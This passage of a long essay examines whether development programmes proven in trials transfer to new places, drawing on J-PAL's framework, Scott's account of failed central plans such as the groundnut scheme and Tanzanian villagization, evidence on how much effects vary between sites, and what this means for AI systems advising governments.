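Many researchers who run trials agree that a result alone does not show what will happen elsewhere. Bates and Glennerster argue that the mechanism, the reason people responded as they did, does apply elsewhere. In a trial that Glennerster helped run in rural India, some mobile vaccination camps gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates once a child was fully vaccinated. In those communities, 39 percent of children were fully vaccinated, compared with 6 percent where there was no programme.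 Lentils might attract nobody in another country, but people in many places put off small efforts that would protect their health later. Trials in several countries have found that a small change in price strongly affects whether people make the effort.

J-PAL's framework builds on this idea by breaking a programme's theory into smaller questions. Planners first check whether local conditions match those the theory requires. They then ask how strong the evidence is for the general behaviour involved, using relevant trials of quite different programmes as well. Finally, they find out whether local organizations can carry the programme out. For the vaccination incentives, checking local conditions meant looking for places where most children had received at least one vaccine but few had received them all. That pattern suggests that parents can reach a clinic and do not oppose vaccines, but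 fail to come back. Sierra Leone, Karachi in Pakistan and Haryana in India all showed it.

The framework can also lead to a recommendation against a programme. Rwanda's government was interested in the Kenyan lessons, which used a ten-minute video and some statistics to teach pupils that older men were more likely than younger men to have HIV. The number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent, probably because the lessons told girls something they had not known. J-PAL's staff and Rwandan health officials spent two weeks surveying Rwandan teenagers and found that most already knew about the difference in risk. The teenagers also greatly overestimated the overall risk. In Rwanda, 1.7 percent of men in their late twenties had HIV, compared with 28 percent in the Kenyan trial district, but 42 percent of the students thought the rate for men in their twenties was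 above 20 percent. Accurate lessons might therefore have reassured them and led to more unprotected sex. J-PAL advised the government to look for other ways to reduce teenage pregnancy.

In *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (2020), Martin Williams proposes a similar procedure called mechanism mapping. The planner lists each step from the programme's inputs to its final outcome, the assumption about local conditions behind each step, and the actual conditions in the new place. A mismatch shows where the programme needs to change. The World Bank evaluation contains enough detail to draw such a map retrospectively for the Bangladesh nutrition project.

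| Step | Assumption | What evaluators found in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| The project teaches the right person | Mothers control the family's food | Only 17 percent of married women in male-headed households decided on daily purchases |
| She receives the advice | Mothers of children on extra food also get counselling | More than a third reported none |
| She learns from it | Counselling changes what mothers know | 63 percent knew that babies should have the first breast milk, compared with 52 percent outside the project |
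| She acts on it | Mothers have the time and money | Many lacked both, and the project did little to close the gap between knowledge and practice |
| The child eats more | Families add the food to the child's usual meals | Some families replaced usual meals with it or shared it out |

Planners could have checked the first assumption with a household survey and the fourth by talking to mothers. To learn how families would share the food, they might have had to try the project in a few villages. But they could check only the assumptions somebody had thought to write down, and people who take it for granted that mothers control the food do not list that as an assumption. A language model might help here because it can quickly suggest dozens of assumptions that a planning team has overlooked, though somebody would still have to find out which were false.

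The reply answers a large part of the objection. A team that followed J-PAL's steps would ask whether the clinics were open, which handles the case where the transport formula failed. The reply also explains how evidence from one place can apply in another that looks nothing like it. Trials in India and Kenya had found that pupils who had fallen behind caught up once teaching matched their level. J-PAL's colleagues in Chicago drew on those trials when they tested tutoring for struggling high-school boys, whose mathematics scores rose considerably. Cartwright agrees that evidence can apply this widely when a shared principle connects the cases. However, the Chicago team ran its own randomized trial, so its success is better evidence that foreign trials are a good source of ideas than that a government can safely skip the local test.

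The framework is weaker when nobody knows the mechanism. A trial can show that a programme worked without showing why. Bates and Glennerster admit they have little evidence on exactly how the Kenyan lessons had such a large effect, so they could not rule out that the lessons would have worked in Rwanda too.

A programme can also set off a process in the new place that played no part in the trial. Cartwright describes a worry among British social workers that, in some communities, a father made to attend parenting classes may feel publicly humiliated and become violent at home, even if the classes teach him what they were meant to. A planner who checked only the links in the original chain would miss this danger, because those links would all hold. J-PAL's team spotted a danger of this sort in Rwanda, but only by thinking beyond the theory of the original programme.

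The framework also does not estimate the size of an effect. A ministry could use it to judge that vaccination incentives are likely to help in Sierra Leone, but not whether they would add 5 points or 30, which it needs to know before choosing between incentives and more nurses. Bates and Glennerster say that if Sierra Leone's clinics could not distribute food to parents, this would be a failure of implementation, not evidence that the Indian result fails to generalize. That is a fair defence of the Indian study, but the programme would still have failed for the minister who paid for the food, so an AI recommendation should include that risk in its forecast.

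J-PAL illustrates its framework with a few successful cases, which cannot show how often its judgements are right. They do show that checking can be quick and simple. In the Rwandan survey, a team spent two weeks asking teenagers what they already believed, and needed no randomization or new theory.

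## The case from centrally planned schemes that failed

Rwanda's government had J-PAL's survey before it acted. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott examined cases in which governments acted without asking the people affected, sometimes with disastrous results. He wanted to explain why plans to improve people's lives had so often made them worse.

### From simplification to plan

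No central government can deal with every detail of a place, so officials draw maps, compile registers and sort people into standard categories. Scott calls this making a society "legible", or readable from the capital. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to see a forest as the volume of timber it would yield. Their figures left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine, and nearly all the plants and animals. The foresters then planted new forests to suit the figures, in neat rows that were easy to map and fell.

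That last step takes Scott's argument further than Cartwright's. In Bangladesh, planners failed to notice that mothers often did not control the family's food. The planners Scott writes about also rebuild a place to match their description of it, so they can destroy a support factor without knowing it existed.

In colonial Malawi, officials planning the lower Shire Valley told farmers to build earth ridges, a standard remedy for soil erosion. On the valley's sandy soil, the ridges tended to cause bigger gullies in the rainy season. In the dry season they made the soil dry out faster and encouraged white ants, which attacked crop roots. Farmers who refused to build the ridges limited the damage, and later research supported them. This is about as clear an external validity failure as the book contains.

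Scott argues that a full-scale disaster requires four conditions together:

- officials simplify nature and society so that they can administer them;
- planners hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state is willing to use force to carry out the design;
- civil society is too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

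Scott does not oppose all planning. The same records can help a government round up a minority or run a welfare system, and he thinks high-modernist ideas could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book in the Austrian school's long argument against central planning. The best-known version of that argument is Friedrich Hayek's claim that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. But Scott rejects Hayek's enthusiasm for markets, which he thinks also simplify and standardize.

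### The East African groundnut scheme

Britain was short of cooking oil and margarine after the Second World War. In 1946 Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, flew over Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, and proposed growing groundnuts (peanuts) on what looked like empty bush. A team of experts spent nine weeks in East Africa and enlarged the plan to 107 mechanized farms of 30,000 acres each, mostly in Tanganyika. The farms were meant to cover 3.21 million acres, roughly the area of Connecticut, and produce at least 600,000 tons a year from 1950.

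Esselborn (2013), in *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme*, recounts that the planners skipped a pilot because they were in a hurry and argued that a small trial could teach them little about farming on such a scale. The cabinet approved the scheme in January 1947, and ships began landing men and machines the next month. Four years later the government gave up and wrote off nearly £36 million, about £900 million in 2011 prices. The operators had cleared less than 7 percent of the planned area and imported more peanuts as seed than they harvested.

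The planners' general figures for tractor hours, fertilizer and yields did not hold in Tanganyika. Kongwa, the first site, got too little rain for peanuts, and its clay soil baked so hard in the dry season that it wore out a ploughshare in five hours. At another site, a plant virus spread through the crop. Jätzold reports in *Die Nachwirkungen des fehlgeschlagenen Erdnuss-Projekts in Ostafrika* that yields per acre were about half the estimate and that clearing cost up to ten times as much as expected.

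Sources differ on how much of this the planners could have known. According to a history from San José State University, there was practically no rainfall data for Kongwa. Esselborn, however, cites weather records showing that it was one of the driest parts of the country, and adds that local people knew it as a land of perpetual drought and that the governor advised against it. Colonial Office agronomists also warned in 1946 that the planners were unlikely to find such large blocks of uniform land. Esselborn's account is much more detailed. If it is right, the planners disregarded a good deal of available local knowledge that could have stopped the scheme.

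The scheme also relied on giant mechanized peanut farms, which nobody had shown to work anywhere, even in America. A mission sent to North America in 1946 found that peanut farmers there generally worked small fields and often preferred mules to tractors.

Poor execution and bad incentives made things worse. The port at Dar es Salaam was badly congested, and at times three-quarters of the tractors were out of action. Staff complained of having to plant "political sunflower", a crop sown mainly to make the acreage look better, and managers tried to conceal the worst problems until after the British election of February 1950. Coercion mattered less, although the authorities broke a strike by African workers in 1947. Better management would probably have reduced the losses without saving the scheme, because Kongwa would still have had too little rain.

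Nick Westcott, a historian of the scheme, writes in the Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* (2020) that Kongwa went back to cattle, the Wagogo people's use for the land before the scheme. In the west and south, local farmers made a good living growing tobacco and cashew nuts on small plots of the cleared land. Westcott thinks these uses would have been better for the country from the start, at a fraction of the cost.

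### Villagization in Tanzania

At independence, about 11 million of Tanganyika's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, the country's first leader, wanted them in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. For years he insisted that nobody should have to move. After disappointing results, he made living in villages compulsory in December 1973, and by 1976 officials had resettled at least 5 million people. Scott calls this the largest forced resettlement in independent Africa up to that time.

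Nyerere's planners were right that a school or a water pipe is cheaper to run for people who live close together. But they also assumed that farmers could move without losing what made their farming work, and that large fields of a single crop would be an improvement.

Officials knew very little about the land they chose. About 60 percent of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Farmers who lived far from their crops could not guard them against pests. Officials moved some people whose farming depended on annual floods to poor soil on higher ground. Crowding people and livestock together often encouraged cholera and cattle disease.

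Tanzania imported huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on it would have bought a cow for every family. Scott blames villagization, but the imports began before most people had been ordered to move into villages, and there was also a drought in those years. The imports are therefore a poor measure of how much harm villagization did.

Coercion did great harm whatever the quality of the sites. Police and officials burned or pulled down houses, and told people that only those who moved would get food aid in a famine. Force also made the planners' ignorance more dangerous, because a farmer who knew that a site had no water could not choose to stay at home.

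Officials had their own reasons to hurry. Their careers depended on how many people they moved, and regions competed to finish first. They often put villages beside main roads, where they were easy to inspect. Nyerere announced that more than 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages and that about 70 percent of the population had moved, but some officials had relabelled existing settlements as planned villages. The campaign was also poorly executed. In the Dodoma region, where the government had rehearsed it in 1970, planning teams had one day for each village.

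Scott argues that more time, skill and kindness would not have saved the programme, because no government could have gathered enough information about how each community lived. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that the campaign was careless. An association of fifteen communal villages had grown up voluntarily in Ruvuma, in the south, from 1960. Neighbouring villages envied its school and milling cooperative, and Nyerere held up one of its villages as a model. The ruling party banned the association in 1968, after its members protested against an order to grow tobacco.

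The Ruvuma villages attracted generous outside funding, so it is hard to tell whether they could have supported themselves. But their members had chosen to join and had worked out their own arrangements, and this was probably a support factor. A government that copied the villages but forced people into them would have removed that factor. Ethiopian officials later visited Tanzania to observe its programme. Full-scale villagization began in Ethiopia in 1985 and was even more brutal than Tanzania's.

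### The Millennium Villages Project

The Millennium Villages Project shows that a central plan can disappoint even when no one uses force. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues at Columbia University's Earth Institute designed it, with the United Nations as a partner, to show that poor African villages could meet the UN's 2015 goals for poverty, health and education. It began in 2005 and grew to 14 sites in ten countries by the end of 2006. A later site in northern Ghana ran from 2012 to 2016, with £11 million from the British government.

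Villages received fertilizer, schools, clinics, roads and water all at once. The first reason for this was the theory of a poverty trap, in which a household's capital this year depends on its capital last year:

Aₜ = f(Aₜ₋₁)

Suppose a family with less than $600 in tools, animals and savings tends to fall back towards $200, because each bad season wipes out more than it can save, while a family with more than $600 tends to grow towards $2,000. If a family with $200 is given $100, it will soon lose the gain. A gift of $500 will take it past $600, and it can then grow out of poverty. If whole villages work this way, small projects will keep failing where one "big push" would succeed.

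The second reason was that combined programmes should support one another. Healthy farmers can make better use of fertilizer, for instance, and a good road helps them sell what they grow. In that case the joint cost of achieving a set of results should be lower than the cost of achieving each one separately:

C(y₁, …, yₙ) < c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ

Here each y is the amount of one result, such as children vaccinated, each c is the cost per unit of that result in a separate programme, and C is the cost of the combined project.

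Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya (2019), in *Aiming High and Falling Low*, tested both ideas in northern Ghana. They compared changes in all 35 project villages with changes in 68 similar villages, using surveys in 2012, as the project was starting, and in each of the next four years. Villagers used the new services. For example, the share visited by community health workers rose by about 48 percentage points relative to the comparison villages. But the project had no measurable effect on monetary poverty, undernutrition or child mortality, and the package cost more than its parts would have cost separately.

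*The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018), a study of ten other sites by researchers including Sachs, was more favourable. Project villages did better than comparison villages on 30 of 40 outcomes, and deaths of children under five were 62 per 1,000 births, compared with 85. But the project met only about a third of its targets, and the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day was 60 percent in both groups.

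The Ghana evaluation is more reliable because its researchers measured both the project villages and the comparison villages at the start of the project. Mitchell and colleagues chose their comparison villages afterwards and had no earlier survey of them. The three sites that appeared to benefit most also had the least information for finding good matches. Still, the Ghana study covers only one site, and the health gains at the others may be real. Both studies found no reduction in poverty as measured by consumption, which is strong evidence against the idea that the project would lift villages out of a poverty trap.

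Ignorance of local conditions explains only part of this failure. Masset and colleagues count redundant services among the causes, and the Ghanaian site already compared fairly well with the rest of the country on school attendance and access to water. But staff had studied local needs before they started, worked with villagers, and dropped some activities that did not work. They struggled to coordinate with local government. At the ten other sites, the project's own spending fell from $66 per person a year in the first half of the project to $25 in the second. The biggest mistake was probably building so much on a theory that hardly anyone had tested. Masset and colleagues conclude that the sponsors should have run and evaluated a pilot first.

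In all three schemes, planners went ahead without good evidence that the whole design worked anywhere. An AI system that recommends a programme after several successful trials has better evidence than they did, but it can still repeat their mistakes about the target setting.

### Why some central plans worked

A collection of failures doesn't show how often central plans fail. Suppose 100 governments copied a design from abroad and ten attempts ended badly. A book about those ten could describe each one accurately and still leave readers thinking that copying always fails. Scott's choice of cases could make planning look worse than it is, much as selective publication makes programmes look better than they are.

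The economist Paul Seabright makes this objection in a review for the London Review of Books. He thinks people are biased towards stories in which experts fail, and offers a counterexample from southern France. A couple with no winemaking experience bought a vineyard and followed two professors' advice on planting it and making the wine. Critics soon compared the result with the great wines of Bordeaux.

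Seabright argues that Scott runs two claims together. Seabright is convinced by the first, that certain schemes failed because planners mistook a neat appearance for success. The second, which Scott never quite says but often implies, is that all plans based on simplification are bound to fail. Yet outsiders can be right where local knowledge is wrong. Seabright points out that modern hygiene and public health have greatly reduced infant deaths, largely by displacing folk wisdom. In many poor countries, some people still believed that a dirty, rusty sickle was fit for cutting a newborn's umbilical cord.

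Scott concedes that controlling an epidemic requires a central body of experts who receive standard reports from hundreds of places. He notes that Soviet collective farms grew wheat fairly well but were bad at fruit and vegetables. Wheat needs little attention between planting and harvest and can survive some mistakes, while raspberries need constant care from people who know the plants.

The eradication of smallpox is the best example of a central design that worked almost everywhere. The World Health Organization began its main campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in about thirty countries, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The vaccine could work anywhere because people share the same biology. It also helped that no animal carried the virus and that most infected people developed an obvious rash, so health workers could find cases by showing villagers a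 picture.

The designers also made the campaign depend on fewer support factors. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive hot journeys without refrigeration, and new staff could quickly learn to use a simple forked needle. Local teams worked out how to find cases and adapted their methods to each place. Some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force and the campaign still succeeded, so coercion does not always make a plan fail.

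The Green Revolution depended more on local conditions. In Mexico, the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug bred short, strong wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over. He grew alternate generations at two sites with different climates and day lengths, and kept the plants that did well at both. In effect, he tested for external validity while developing the wheat. Indian scientists then ran their own trials and crossed the new wheat with local varieties. Farmers could watch a neighbour's field before deciding whether to plant it. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

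The new seeds did best where farmers had irrigation, fertilizer and a reliable buyer, as in Punjab. They spread much less in sub-Saharan Africa, where most farms depended on rain and many people grew other crops. Seabright blames Africa's poor results mainly on social and institutional disasters that hurt all farmers, rather than on agricultural science. That may be fair to the science, but a minister deciding whether to buy the seed also needs to know whether roads and markets will function.

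Speed may matter too. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, suggests that Western farming succeeded partly because farmers adopted improvements one at a time and saw how each worked, while Tanzania's planners imposed a whole system at once. As a counterexample, Alexander notes that Japan's rulers transformed their country very quickly after 1868, with great success. Gradual change is still safer when a government does not know which conditions matter, because it can stop before a mistake spreads nationwide.

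These cases suggest that a central plan works well across different places when it relies on causes that are much the same everywhere and its support factors are few or easy to supply. By that standard, an AI recommendation to distribute a vaccine deserves more trust than one to reorganize village farming. Many development programmes, including school lunches, fall between the two.

### Comparing an AI adviser with Scott's planners

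An AI adviser clearly meets the condition of simplification. ImpactAI's database, for example, simplifies trial reports that are themselves simplified accounts of a place. If many governments used the same system, a single omission could affect all of them.

Language models can also read interviews, complaints and anthropology, which the old planners left out of their tables. Henry Farrell observes in *High Modernism made our world* (2024) that these models differ from the rigid rules Scott criticized but also lack a farmer's practical knowledge. He leaves open whether they will worsen or ease the problems Scott describes.

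An AI system would probably have been most useful in the groundnut case. If it had reviewed the plan in 1946, it could have compared Kongwa's rainfall with what peanuts need and found that American growers often used mules. It would have been less useful in Tanzania, where farmers held much of the relevant knowledge and nobody had written it down.

An AI adviser need not supply high-modernist ideology, an excessive faith in scientific planning. A system that gives a wide interval with its forecast shows that its advice may fail, which Nyerere's planners rarely admitted. But the people who build or buy the system may still have that faith. An official who gives the minister only the middle figure hides the forecast's uncertainty, and a vendor may have a commercial reason to encourage overconfidence.

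Whether the condition of authoritarian power is met depends on the government using the AI, because an AI adviser cannot itself burn down a house or withhold famine relief. The same advice to bring services together in villages could lead one government to offer free building plots and another to send in the army. AI could make coercion easier, though, if a government used it to monitor who had obeyed.

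The strength of civil society also varies by country. In Dodoma, villagers once threw an agricultural officer out of a meeting for refusing to let them discuss a decision about their land. People may find it harder to contest a recommendation when it comes from an AI system instead of a person in the room, especially if officials cannot explain it. Whether people can contest it depends largely on the safeguards their government adopts.

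Scott's theory therefore gives little reason to think that AI advice alone would cause another villagization, but more reason to worry about governments that already use force and could now cite AI advice to justify their plans. In democracies, the more likely danger is an expensive scheme that achieves less than expected. An elected British government supported the groundnut scheme, although the people of Tanganyika had no vote on it, and the Millennium Villages Project forced nobody to take part.

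### Political choices in technical form

James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) raises a different objection, that expert advice can hide a political choice even when its facts are correct. Ferguson, an anthropologist, studied a rural development project that the World Bank and Canada funded from 1975 in Lesotho's Thaba-Tseka district. Many rural families in Lesotho lived mainly on wages that men earned in South African mines, but the World Bank had described the country as a traditional farming society largely cut off from the modern economy.

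Ferguson argues that the mistaken description was useful to the agencies because they could offer roads, better livestock and training for farmers, but could do little about apartheid or miners' pay. The project did little for farming, partly because planners had hoped families would sell their cattle, but families wanted to keep them as savings for when the men stopped working. It did leave behind a road and a stronger government presence in the district. Ferguson concludes that presenting poverty as a technical problem can extend a government's power without anyone debating whether it should, even if nobody planned that result.

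The Lowy Institute's *Artificial development* (2026) makes a similar charge about AI. It argues that development agencies keep turning to new technology in the hope of avoiding politics. Some expected Facebook to strengthen democracy in Myanmar, but it helped spread hatred and ethnic violence there. The essay accepts that technology works well on technical problems, such as delivering digital cash transfers, which reached more than a billion people during the COVID-19 pandemic. An algorithm can also identify children who are likely to leave school, but it cannot make a government care about keeping them there.

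This objection applies to human advisers as well, and a single project in Lesotho cannot show how common the problem is. A careful AI system could help by setting out who gains and loses from each option. But a system that relies on randomized trials will tend to recommend things that researchers can assign at random, which is much easier with school lunches and uniforms than with land reform or miners' wages. If a ministry asks such a system how to raise school attendance in a district, it may get an excellent comparison of lunches and uniforms even though children there stay at home because politicians gave the teaching jobs to supporters who never turn up.

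## How much effects change between places and between pilot and government programme

Optimists, critics of trials and critics of central planning all accept that a programme's effect differs from place to place, but they disagree about how much. A ministry can reasonably adopt whatever has worked best on average if the differences are small, but if they are large, the average is a poor guide to any particular district, however many trials went into it.

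### The between-site model

In the random-effects forecast, the measured effect at a site is Y = θ + e, where θ is the true effect there and e is sampling error. As before, τ² is the variance of the true effects around their mean μ.

Suppose a programme has a mean effect of 0.10 SD, and τ is 0.15 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of new sites will have effects within 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or between about −0.19 and 0.39 SD. Zero is two-thirds of τ below the mean, so about one site in four will have a negative effect. If τ were 0.05 SD instead, the range would be about 0 to 0.20 SD, and only about 2 percent of sites would have a negative effect.

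Variation also makes rankings of programmes unreliable. Suppose a rival programme has a mean effect of 0.05 SD and the same τ of 0.15, and the two programmes' effects vary independently. The programme with the higher mean will then be better in only about 59 percent of places, though a ministry that knew nothing else about its district should still choose it.

Researchers observe Y, an estimate of the true effect θ. The variance of Y across studies is τ², the variance of the true effects, plus the variance of the sampling error, so τ can't be read directly from the spread of published results. Twenty small trials of a programme that had exactly the same effect everywhere would still produce different estimates.

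### Vivalt's 635 evaluations

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) is the broadest attempt to measure how much the effects of development programmes vary. It covers 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, including bed nets, school meals, microfinance and rural electrification. About three-quarters were randomized trials. Effects varied a great deal. Collins reports in *Generalisability*, a guide to trial design, that for the median pairing of programme and outcome, one study's result correctly predicted the sign of a similar study's effect only 61 percent of the time. A simple prediction of the effect's size was typically wrong by about 249 percent.

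The second figure sounds worse than it is because many programmes have average effects close to zero. An error of 0.05 SD is 250 percent of an effect of 0.02 SD, but it makes little practical difference. In absolute terms, when each study was predicted from the average of the others, the median error was 0.093 SD, which Vivalt later used as a benchmark for AI forecasts. That is still larger than the mean effect of 0.07 SD in ImpactAI's database.

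An AI system that ranks programmes by their average effects may also put first the ones whose results are least likely to hold elsewhere. Vivalt's 2019 presentation of *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* sorts 57 pairings of programme and outcome into thirds by the size of the average effect, and again by how much the effect varied between studies (τ²). Of the 19 pairings with the largest averages, 13 were also in the third that varied most, and only one was in the third that varied least. Part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, since a single extreme result raises both the average and the variation.

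The system could do much better if the features of each study explained why its result differed from the rest. For ten pairings, Vivalt picked the single feature that best fitted the results and calculated how much variation remained. τ² fell by about a quarter or less in six pairings and rose slightly in two. It fell by about 70 percent in the other two, which were the effects of deworming on children's weight and on their weight for height. But these had only nine and five studies, and with so few, a feature chosen because it fits best may fit by chance.

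Vivalt is more hopeful in the published abstract, writing that study characteristics can reduce the variation "appreciably". The difference may come from using several characteristics together, but in most of the ten cases the gain is too small for a ministry to count on.

The variation may still be predictable despite these results. Vivalt's team coded the characteristics of each programme and its participants, but the information was often too sparse to use. A language model that read the full text of every paper might recover more of this information where the researchers wrote it down.

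*From Local to Global* (2019) tests how well results from some countries and years predict results in others. It uses a natural experiment that has occurred in many countries. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, which makes it possible to measure how an extra child affects a mother's work. Data on individuals reduced the prediction error, but data on their surroundings reduced it far more. This suggests that adjusting a result only for who lives in the target district may not be enough to predict the effect there, though one natural experiment on fertility may not represent development programmes in general.

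### Meager's seven microcredit trials

Rachael Meager reached a more encouraging conclusion about microcredit (small loans to poor households) in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019). Meager combined household data from seven randomized trials, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The programmes' average interest rates ranged from 12 percent a year in Ethiopia to 100 percent in Mexico. Some lenders opened branches in new communities, while others lent to applicants they would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

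Meager's method estimates the mean, τ and every site's true effect at the same time. In its simplest form, the best estimate for a site is

(Y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where σ is the standard error of that site's trial. A noisy result moves a long way towards the mean, and a precise one hardly moves. With a mean of 0.10 and τ of 0.15, for example, a trial that measured 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20 would give a best estimate of about 0.21.

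Across the six outcomes that Meager studied, about 60 percent of the variation in measured effects was sampling error. Pritchett and Sandefur had compared the trials' estimates one by one, so they counted this noise as real differences between places and made the external validity problem look worse than it was.

In Vivalt's data, by contrast, sampling error accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. The two figures can differ even if the true effects vary equally, because the share also depends on how precise the trials are. If τ is 0.15, sampling error makes up 10 percent of the variance when each trial has a standard error of 0.05, and 59 percent when each has a standard error of 0.18. Microcredit trials are noisy because household profits are hard to measure precisely. Meager suggests that Vivalt may also have found more variation because the 635 evaluations include non-randomized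 studies.

A ministry needs a forecast for the next site, and Meager's results are sobering on that too. The average effect on profit was about $7 per household every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, compared with average profits of about $95 without the extra credit. The next comparable site has a 50 percent chance of an effect between $0 and $11, a 25 percent chance of a larger one and a 25 percent chance of a negative one, the same chance of a negative effect as in the worked example above. An analyst who pooled the data and ignored the differences between sites would have reported a 95 percent interval about a third as wide.

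Meager also found that much of the variation was among households that already ran a business. For households with no previous business, the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every country that had the data. Those with a business gained more on average, but their results differed widely between countries. The trial in India had found a large benefit for this group, and a ministry that read only that paper might have aimed its loans at existing business owners. In some other countries the effect on them was negligible or even negative. Interest rates and other economic features of the loans predicted the differences between countries better than the design of the trials did, although seven trials are too few to support a firm conclusion.

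It is also unclear which effect the average measures. Morduch (2020), in *Why the Microcredit RCTs Failed to Answer the Biggest Questions*, objects that the trials reveal less than people had hoped about whether lenders like Bangladesh's Grameen Bank have helped on average. In five of Meager's seven sites, other microcredit lenders were already competing for customers, so the trials there measured the effect of more microcredit. That could be quite different from the effect of the first lender to reach a remote area.

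An earlier draft, Meager's *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015), states that the forecast applies only to places that could plausibly have hosted one of the trials. The model therefore gives no estimate of τ for a district with no roads and no functioning lender.

### Tutoring by phone in five countries

Some programmes have worked nearly everywhere researchers tried them, which pooled figures can hide. When COVID-19 closed schools in Botswana in 2020, the charity Youth Impact had instructors phone primary pupils to teach them arithmetic. In a trial there, the calls raised scores by 0.12 SD. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) reports later tests of the calls in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda, with almost 17,000 households.

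Each child received a 20-minute call every week for eight weeks. The tutor ended each call with one question to check what the child had learned, and used the answer to choose the next lesson. For example, a child who got an addition question right moved on to subtraction, and otherwise practised addition again. Calls combined with text messages raised scores in all five countries, by 0.33 SD on average. Text messages alone raised scores in Uganda and slightly in the Philippines, but had no detectable effect in Kenya or Nepal.

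The effect was 0.12 SD in Botswana, 0.45 SD in the Philippines and 0.89 SD in Uganda. A ministry in Uganda that relied on the Botswana result would have expected less than a seventh of the effect measured there. Underestimating a programme this way is much less harmful than buying one that does nothing, but it could still lead the ministry to choose a different programme.

Angrist and colleagues point out that the effects were largest where schools had been closed longest. In Uganda, where schools closed for nearly two years, the share of fourth-grade pupils who could divide fell from about 17 percent to 10 percent without the calls, but was 48 percent with them. The effects also grew from each trial to the next, perhaps because the tutors' training and methods improved. The last two trials were in the Philippines and Uganda, which also had the longest closures, so five countries are too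 few to separate the two explanations. If longer closures explain the larger effects, a government whose schools are open should expect an effect well below 0.33 SD.

Phone tutoring has also failed to raise test scores. In a 2020 randomized trial with 4,399 primary pupils in Sierra Leone, calls from teachers during school closures slightly increased educational activity but had no effect on mathematics or language scores. The calls were meant to support radio lessons, yet one in three children who received them said they never listened to educational radio. A database that filed both programmes under "phone tutoring" would show a difference between countries, when much of it may be due to the type of call.

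### The graduation programme in six countries

The Bangladeshi charity BRAC pioneered the "graduation" programme, which tries to lift very poor families out of poverty permanently. Each family receives an asset such as goats or hens, along with training, regular visits, help with saving, and some cash or food to live on while the animals grow. In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues published coordinated randomized trials of the programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, covering about 10,500 households. A year after the support ended, participating families still consumed about 5 percent more on average than comparison families. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs everywhere except Honduras, where many families received chickens that died of disease.

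The gains in India lasted. Ten years after the transfer, families that had received assets earned about $650 a month at US prices, compared with about $480 for those that had not. Jayachandran and Olken (2026) reproduce these results in *Program Report*, a review of recent development research.

Even so, Jonathan Bauchet and colleagues found no net benefit from a similar programme in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Wages there were rising, and families in the comparison group did about as well from paid work as participants did from their animals.

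An effect is a difference from what would have happened without the programme. The tutoring calls had such a large effect in Uganda partly because children would otherwise have had almost no schooling, and livestock had so little effect in Andhra Pradesh because people could otherwise earn a decent wage. This source of variation is easier to deal with than most because a ministry can usually find out what people in its district already do. An AI system should ask for that information before it forecasts an effect.

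### What happens at scale

Vivalt found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or NGOs, even after controlling for sample size. The gap in the 2019 estimates is about 0.05 standard deviations, which is large compared with a typical effect of 0.07.

Ministries have less evidence on government programmes than they would want. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), calculates that only 14.1 percent of the trials in the economics profession's largest registry involved a government. It adds that the failure of many programmes to repeat their results in new settings remains a key challenge, and may be one reason policymakers give little weight to evaluations.

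The cleanest comparison between an NGO and a government comes from Kenya. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. When the Kenyan government decided to hire 18,000 such teachers, Tessa Bold and colleagues arranged a randomized trial within the reform, in schools across the country. An international NGO hired the extra teacher in some schools and the government hired one in others, on identical contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the NGO's schools and not at all in the government's. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* (Vivalt 2015) cites an earlier version of this work as evidence that similar programmes can produce different results even in similar environments.

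Contract teachers were effective across very different parts of Kenya when the NGO employed them, but not when the government did. An AI system that compared districts by income, literacy and rainfall would have found no problem with recommending contract teachers to the Kenyan government.

No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh, failed in much the same place where it had first succeeded. Farm work there is scarce in the months before the rice harvest, and many families go hungry. In 2008 researchers offered households about $8.50, roughly the cost of a bus ticket, if somebody went to look for work elsewhere. The share of households that sent a migrant rose by 22 percentage points, and the migrants' families ate better. Based on this finding, the American charity Evidence Action set up No Lean Season, which offered small travel loans through a local partner. But a randomized trial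 of the expanded programme in 2017 found no clear effect on migration, income or consumption, and Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019.

### Why programmes weaken as they grow

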